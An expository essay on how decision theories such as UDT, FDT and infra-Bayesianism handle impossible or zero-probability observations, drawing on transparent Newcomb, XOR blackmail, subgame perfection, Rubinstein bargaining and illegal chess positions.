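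Under causal decision theory, an agent that sees a full box should take both boxes, since its choice can't change the contents. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice if the predictor is slightly fallible, because the agent can already see what is in the box and its choice provides no further evidence about it. If the predictor is perfect, taking both has probability zero once the agent has seen a full box, so its value is undefined (0/0). The dispute remains even when the observation is rare rather than impossible, because with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that always take both average $11,000, while agents that take one box on seeing a full one and both otherwise average $990,010.

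### Fixing a response to every input

An updateless agent settles its responses before it looks at anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

Here *f* is a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input, *E* is a possible history of the world, *M(f,E)* is the probability the agent gives to that history if the agent implements *f*, and *U(E)* is the history's utility. The agent finds the mapping *f\** with the highest score. Given an input *X*, it returns *f\*(X)*.

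The sum does not depend on which input the agent has received. In the transparent problem, a mapping that takes one box on the input "full" leads to a history worth 1,000,000, so the agent adopts such a mapping and still takes one box when it sees the money. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the fair problems under these theories are those where the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input. Under timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually receives.

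The formula gives every response to an input the same score if the input occurs in none of the histories that the agent considers and nobody asks about it. An agent that received such an input anyway would then follow an arbitrary instruction.

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Nate Soares describes how such an agent might reason *after* making an observation. His example is XOR blackmail, the case of the termites and the letter asking for $1,000. The house owner's policy determines when she gets the letter:

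| Her policy | With termites | Without termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on getting the letter | No letter | Letter |
| Refuse on getting the letter | Letter | No letter |

Soares's correspondent thought that refusing was the best policy in advance, but that an owner already holding the letter should pay, since paying would mean there were no termites. Soares replied that paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, only in which worlds the letter arrives. The owner should therefore not assume that the situation she observes is consistent. If there are no termites, her refusal makes it contradictory, so the predictor never sends the letter.

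Soares holds that all choice works this way, and that a designer writes a program so that the bad outputs are the ones that contradict its code. This describes well what a decision procedure is for, but it doesn't settle which contradictions an agent should imagine. Soares agrees that this is the point in dispute.

### Responding to a representation

The writer Chris Leong thinks that talk of responding to an impossible situation is confused. Leong's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who is a perfect predictor finds a traveller stranded in the desert and gives him a lift only if he will pay on reaching town. The driver would never give a lift to a traveller who would never pay, so it is contradictory to suppose that such a traveller is in town and the driver is a perfect predictor. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so all impossible situations are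 logically equivalent. An agent whose response depended only on the situation would therefore have to respond in the same way to every impossible situation in every problem, and it would be useless to ask what the traveller would do in town.

Leong's solution is to ask about the agent's input instead. In a simplified form, the method has three steps:

1. List the sequences of observations in the problem, such as "in the desert, then in town" and "in the desert, then left there".
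2. Give each sequence a number that stands for the world it appears to describe.
3. Have the decision algorithm take the number, not the world, and return an action.

The traveller who never pays could not be in town, but his algorithm still returns "don't pay" when it receives the number for being in town. The driver predicts that output. Two contradictory situations can have different numbers, so the agent can respond to them differently. Nolan's impossible worlds also distinguish contradictory situations, but a program can't take a world as input the way it can take a number.

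A commenter replied that if an input stands for an impossible situation, and one can work out what the agent does with that input, then one can reason about the situation, so calling the original question meaningless is misleading. The commenter preferred to replace the agent in the description of the world with each possible policy in turn, which avoids contradictions in the same way as replacing the agent's program. Leong answered that one still has to explain which fact about a real traveller makes the driver leave him behind, and the output on an input is such a fact. Leong later noticed that UDT already separates inputs from situations in much the same way, so the proposal is best seen as an explanation of why UDT is well defined on inputs that never occur.

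*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, also by Leong, applies the idea to the boxes. Read literally, the problem contains no choice, because an agent that sees a full box in front of a perfect predictor is certain to take only one box. A real decision requires relaxing an assumption. Leong earlier advised erasing the fact that the agent sees a full box, but here advises weakening it to "the agent sees a full box, *or* the predictor simulates the agent seeing one". Taking both boxes is then consistent with the description, because it can happen in the simulation. Leong regards the choice of which assumption to relax as a social convention about what counts as the same problem, and not something a mathematical proof could establish.

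In the comments, another reader wrote a small program to show that taking both boxes was a consistent outcome, and asked which line Leong disputed. Leong disputed none of them, but thought that treating the program as a version of the problem needed justification, because in the usual wording "you", rather than a copy of you, see the box. The two then agreed that they did not really disagree. The exchange shows that the philosophical step is in translating the story into a program, and that the program itself contains nothing impossible.

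Some people go further and propose that the agent should suspect that it *is* the simulation. An agent that gives this a probability of one half can take one box for purely causal reasons, because doing so has an even chance of causing the predictor to add a million and otherwise loses only a thousand. Leong rejects this, arguing that a predictor needs to copy only the parts of an agent that make the decision, and that such a copy need not share the agent's goals or anything else about it.

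### Leaving out what cannot happen

A simpler proposal is that outcomes an agent knows to be impossible shouldn't affect its choice. *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (Oesterheld, 2017) puts this principle forward because the two sides of Newcomb's problem disagree even about what seems most basic. *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* applies the same idea to the ordinary payoff table, crossing out the two cells in which the prediction is wrong and calling it an "epistemic failure" to consider them. An agent that ignores those cells takes one box.

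When the boxes are transparent, the principle doesn't clearly favor either choice. An agent that sees a full box knows it can't end up with $0 or $1,000. If it excludes only those outcomes, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If it also excludes the outcome that a perfect predictor rules out, which is taking both boxes and getting $1,001,000, only $1,000,000 remains and it has nothing to compare.

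The result also depends on when the outcome is impossible. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 that the predictor may pay on tails is possible before the toss but impossible once the coin has landed heads. A reader suggested restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible when the agent decides. Under that restriction, an agent that decides after the toss refuses to pay the $100, while one that chooses a policy beforehand agrees to pay it. The principle then amounts to rejecting updateless reasoning, and it offers someone who accepts UDT no separate reason to do so.

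The Bomb case is a better objection to following a plan made in advance. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box if it expects the agent to choose the right-hand one, and otherwise leaves the left-hand box empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb, yet functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, although the agent will burn to death. In the usual version, the right-hand box costs $100. A policy of going left even on seeing a bomb leads to death with probability 10⁻²⁴, whereas a policy of going right on seeing one costs $100 almost every time. Going left is therefore the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid dying.

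Many people find this answer absurd, and the arithmetic is unlikely to change their minds. But the case depends on the predictor having a tiny chance of error. If the predictor were perfect, no agent with a policy of going left would ever see a bomb, so nobody would burn. The objection therefore applies to nearly impossible observations, where the policy harms some unlucky agent, and has less force against a policy that never harms anyone.

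### Which questions a predictor may ask

Demski asks what it takes to put an agent into a decision problem. He defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a set of beliefs and a list of available actions and returns an action. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The problem may call the procedure several times with different beliefs, but has no access to its source code. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what then happens.

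This gives a way to judge objections to a decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is told that, among agents like it, those who smoke tend to have the lesion. But everyone who follows causal decision theory smokes, with or without the lesion, so the statistics are false of them. A critic can't fault causal decision theory for how it performs in a problem that could not arise for anyone who used it.

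Transparent Newcomb is harder to classify, because the predictor may ask about a full box that does not exist. Demski offers two standards. Under *observation calibration*, the predictor may present a false observation as long as the agent's beliefs are otherwise accurate. Under *subjective-state calibration*, the predictor may not fool the agent, so it can ask only what the agent would do on seeing what *appears* to be a full box. The agent must also have accurate probabilities about whether the box is real or imagined by the predictor.

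The first standard favours UDT, which does best on average in any problem that meets it. The second suits agents that update on what they see, because it gives them the information they need to choose well at the time. Demski prefers the first because it seems more general, though he might be persuaded that the two are equivalent. He admits that UDT needs the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything, which a decision problem of this kind doesn't specify, while an agent that updates needs only its present beliefs.

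### Hypotheses that an observation refutes

Vanessa Kosoy objects to planning for impossible observations because an agent that has to learn how the world works keeps several hypotheses and drops those that its observations refute. If one hypothesis implies that the agent will never see a full box, and the agent sees one, it should discard that hypothesis and act on the ones that remain. UDT requires it to keep following the policy that was best according to a hypothesis it now knows to be false. Kosoy concluded that no learning agent could do this, and leaned towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in such problems.

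Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agent fails in the perfect version of transparent Newcomb. The Nirvana trick rewards an agent for contradicting a prediction, but if the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty, the agent never gets the chance to contradict it. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent can contradict the prediction and the trick works again. Kosoy therefore proposed that a fair problem must be pseudocausal, meaning roughly that responses to observations with probability zero make no difference. Every theory needs some limit on which problems count as fair. For example, a problem could reward agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't show that rational agents should choose this way.

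A critic replied that a good learning agent should solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but did not have a proof.

The argument is convincing for an agent that might be wrong about its surroundings, and it fixes a gap in McAllister's formula, where an unexpected input leads to an arbitrary response. It is weaker for an agent that has good reason to believe in the predictor. Seeing a full box doesn't refute the hypothesis "a predictor will test my program on a full box", because that hypothesis implies that the program *will* receive that input, even if only in the predictor's simulation.

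Kosoy later qualified her claim along similar lines, after her spouse Marcus pointed out a mistake. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a version of her theory in which the agent's hypotheses also cover which computations the world runs. An agent of this kind would take one box in a repeated transparent Newcomb problem where the predictor asks about a full box, so pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for it. It still departs from UDT in more complicated cases:

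- The agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. The physicalist agent may take both, because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as someone else, whose behaviour it can't predict.
- The agent sees a light that could be red or green but is always red, and then presses a button. The predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. A UDT agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, and so collects the full amount. The physicalist agent may take both either way, because if it remembered seeing green, it would have to revise everything it believed about the world.

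The second example contains a narrower version of Kosoy's original argument. An agent can plan for an input that a predictor will feed it, but once it observes something its model of the world ruled out, it has no reason to trust that model.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Economists met the same difficulty in games where players move in turn. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm controls. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. Each cell gives the entrant's payoff and then the incumbent's:

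| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would share |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Entrant enters | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight if it entered. The threat to fight raises the incumbent's payoff from 2 to 5, and the incumbent never has to carry it out because the entrant stays out.

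The economist Reinhard Selten thought the entrant should not believe the threat, since once the entrant has entered, the incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 2 from sharing. His remedy, *subgame perfection*, requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every point where the rest of the game can be treated as a game of its own, including points the players never reach. Only the equilibrium with entry meets this requirement.

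Selten also proposed a test based on small errors. Suppose the entrant plans to stay out but enters by mistake with probability *ε*. Fighting then gives the incumbent an expected payoff 3*ε* lower than sharing does, so it should share however small *ε* is. The error gives the unreached point a positive probability, just as random exploration does for actions an agent would otherwise not take.

An updateless incumbent reaches the opposite conclusion if the entrant can read its program. Let the entrant predict the incumbent's response correctly, and then do the opposite of what it intended with probability *ε*. A policy of fighting earns the incumbent

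$$5(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 5 - 6\varepsilon,$$

and a policy of sharing earns 2(1 − *ε*) + 5*ε* = 2 + 3*ε*. Fighting is better whenever *ε* is below one third. Small errors favour sharing if the entrant's plan is fixed, and fighting if the plan depends on the incumbent's policy. Selten's incumbent resembles the agent that takes both boxes once it sees a million dollars, and the updateless incumbent resembles the one that leaves the thousand behind. The updateless policy has its own weakness, though, because an entrant that had committed itself to entering whatever the incumbent's policy would leave the incumbent better off sharing.

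To find a subgame-perfect strategy, a player works backwards from the last move and may have to ask what a rational opponent would do at a point that rational players would never have reached. In a note to MIRI's exchange, the philosopher Ben Levinstein compares this puzzle to the owner holding a letter that her own policy rules out.

### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Subgame perfection is often not enough when players have private information, because the right response to an unexpected move depends on what it reveals about the player who made it. Players usually learn from a move by Bayes's rule, but the rule gives 0/0 if the move had probability zero, so the theorist has to specify what the other players believe after seeing it.

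Ariel Rubinstein's 1985 bargaining model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Ann and Carl take turns proposing how to divide $100, and Ann makes the first offer. Each round of delay costs Ann $2. It costs Carl $3 if he is weak and $1 if he is strong, but Ann doesn't know which he is and thinks the two equally likely. If she knew he was weak, she could outlast him and would get the whole $100 whenever it was her turn to propose, but if she knew he was strong, she would get only $1.

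Now consider what Ann believes if Carl unexpectedly turns down her offer.

If Ann's beliefs are optimistic, she concludes from a refusal that Carl is weak. She then expects $100 in the next round, less $2 for the delay, so she accepts no counteroffer below $98. Carl can get at most $2 by refusing. After paying for the delay, he gains $1 if he is strong and loses $1 if he is weak. In equilibrium, Ann offers him $1, he accepts, and she keeps $99.

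With **pessimistic beliefs**, Ann concludes that Carl is strong. She expects only $1 in the next round, which would not cover the cost of waiting, so she accepts any counteroffer. Carl can therefore claim the whole $100, which is worth $99 to him if he is strong and $97 if he is weak. Ann does best to offer him $99 at once and keep $1. If she offered $97, only a weak Carl would accept, and she would average 50 cents.

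Carl accepts the opening offer in both equilibria, so Ann never sees him refuse it. Her belief about what a refusal would mean moves $98 from one player to the other, and nothing that happens in the game can show that the belief is mistaken.

Rubinstein proposed restricting such beliefs. If Carl refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer that would benefit him only if he were strong, Ann should conclude that he is strong. In the optimistic equilibrium, Carl could refuse the $1 and propose to keep $3. This would leave a strong Carl with $2 after the delay and a weak Carl with nothing, so only a strong Carl would gain by refusing the $1. Ann should therefore believe that he is strong and accept, which means that her keeping $99 is no longer an equilibrium. This restriction is more informative than assuming small errors of no particular kind, because it takes into account who would have had a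 reason to make the unexpected move, but it applies only to moves that someone could have a reason to make.

### Illegal positions in chess

Players can also reason about positions that the rules exclude. Morales Carbonell, in *Game Counterpossibles*, considers a chessboard with a white bishop on g1 and white pawns on f2 and h2, their starting squares. The bishop could have reached g1 only through one of those two squares, and pawns never move backwards, so no legal game leads to this position. Someone working this out may still accept that if the position had arisen, the bishop would have come along one of the two diagonals. The chess composer Sam Loyd told people who called such positions impossible that "they are in that position; I put them there myself". Similarly, a predictor could feed agent() the input "full" even if agent() had ruled it out.

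Another of Morales Carbonell's examples is a chess problem in which White can win in one move only by promoting a pawn to a *black* knight, which blocks the black king's escape. Modern rules forbid this, but some nineteenth-century rules did not mention the colour of the new piece. The conditional "if White made this move, White would win" seems true, and not trivially so. A vacuist could say that it is about a different game in which the move is legal. Morales Carbonell replies that it is more natural to say that the new rule changed chess than that it replaced chess with another game.

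He doesn't think these conditionals can guide a player, since anyone who acted on the one about the black knight would be breaking the rules. They are useful to people who compose problems or decide what the rules should be. This distinction fits the choice between policies fairly well. An agent facing a visibly full box is like a player mid-game, and has little use for a conditional about a move it can't make. A designer who decides how agent() will respond to "full" is closer to someone writing the rules, and needs to know what would follow from each version. Under UDT, the agent takes the designer's position even while playing. Morales Carbonell notes that at least one real game combines the two roles: in Nomic, invented by the philosopher Peter Suber, players can change the rules as a move.
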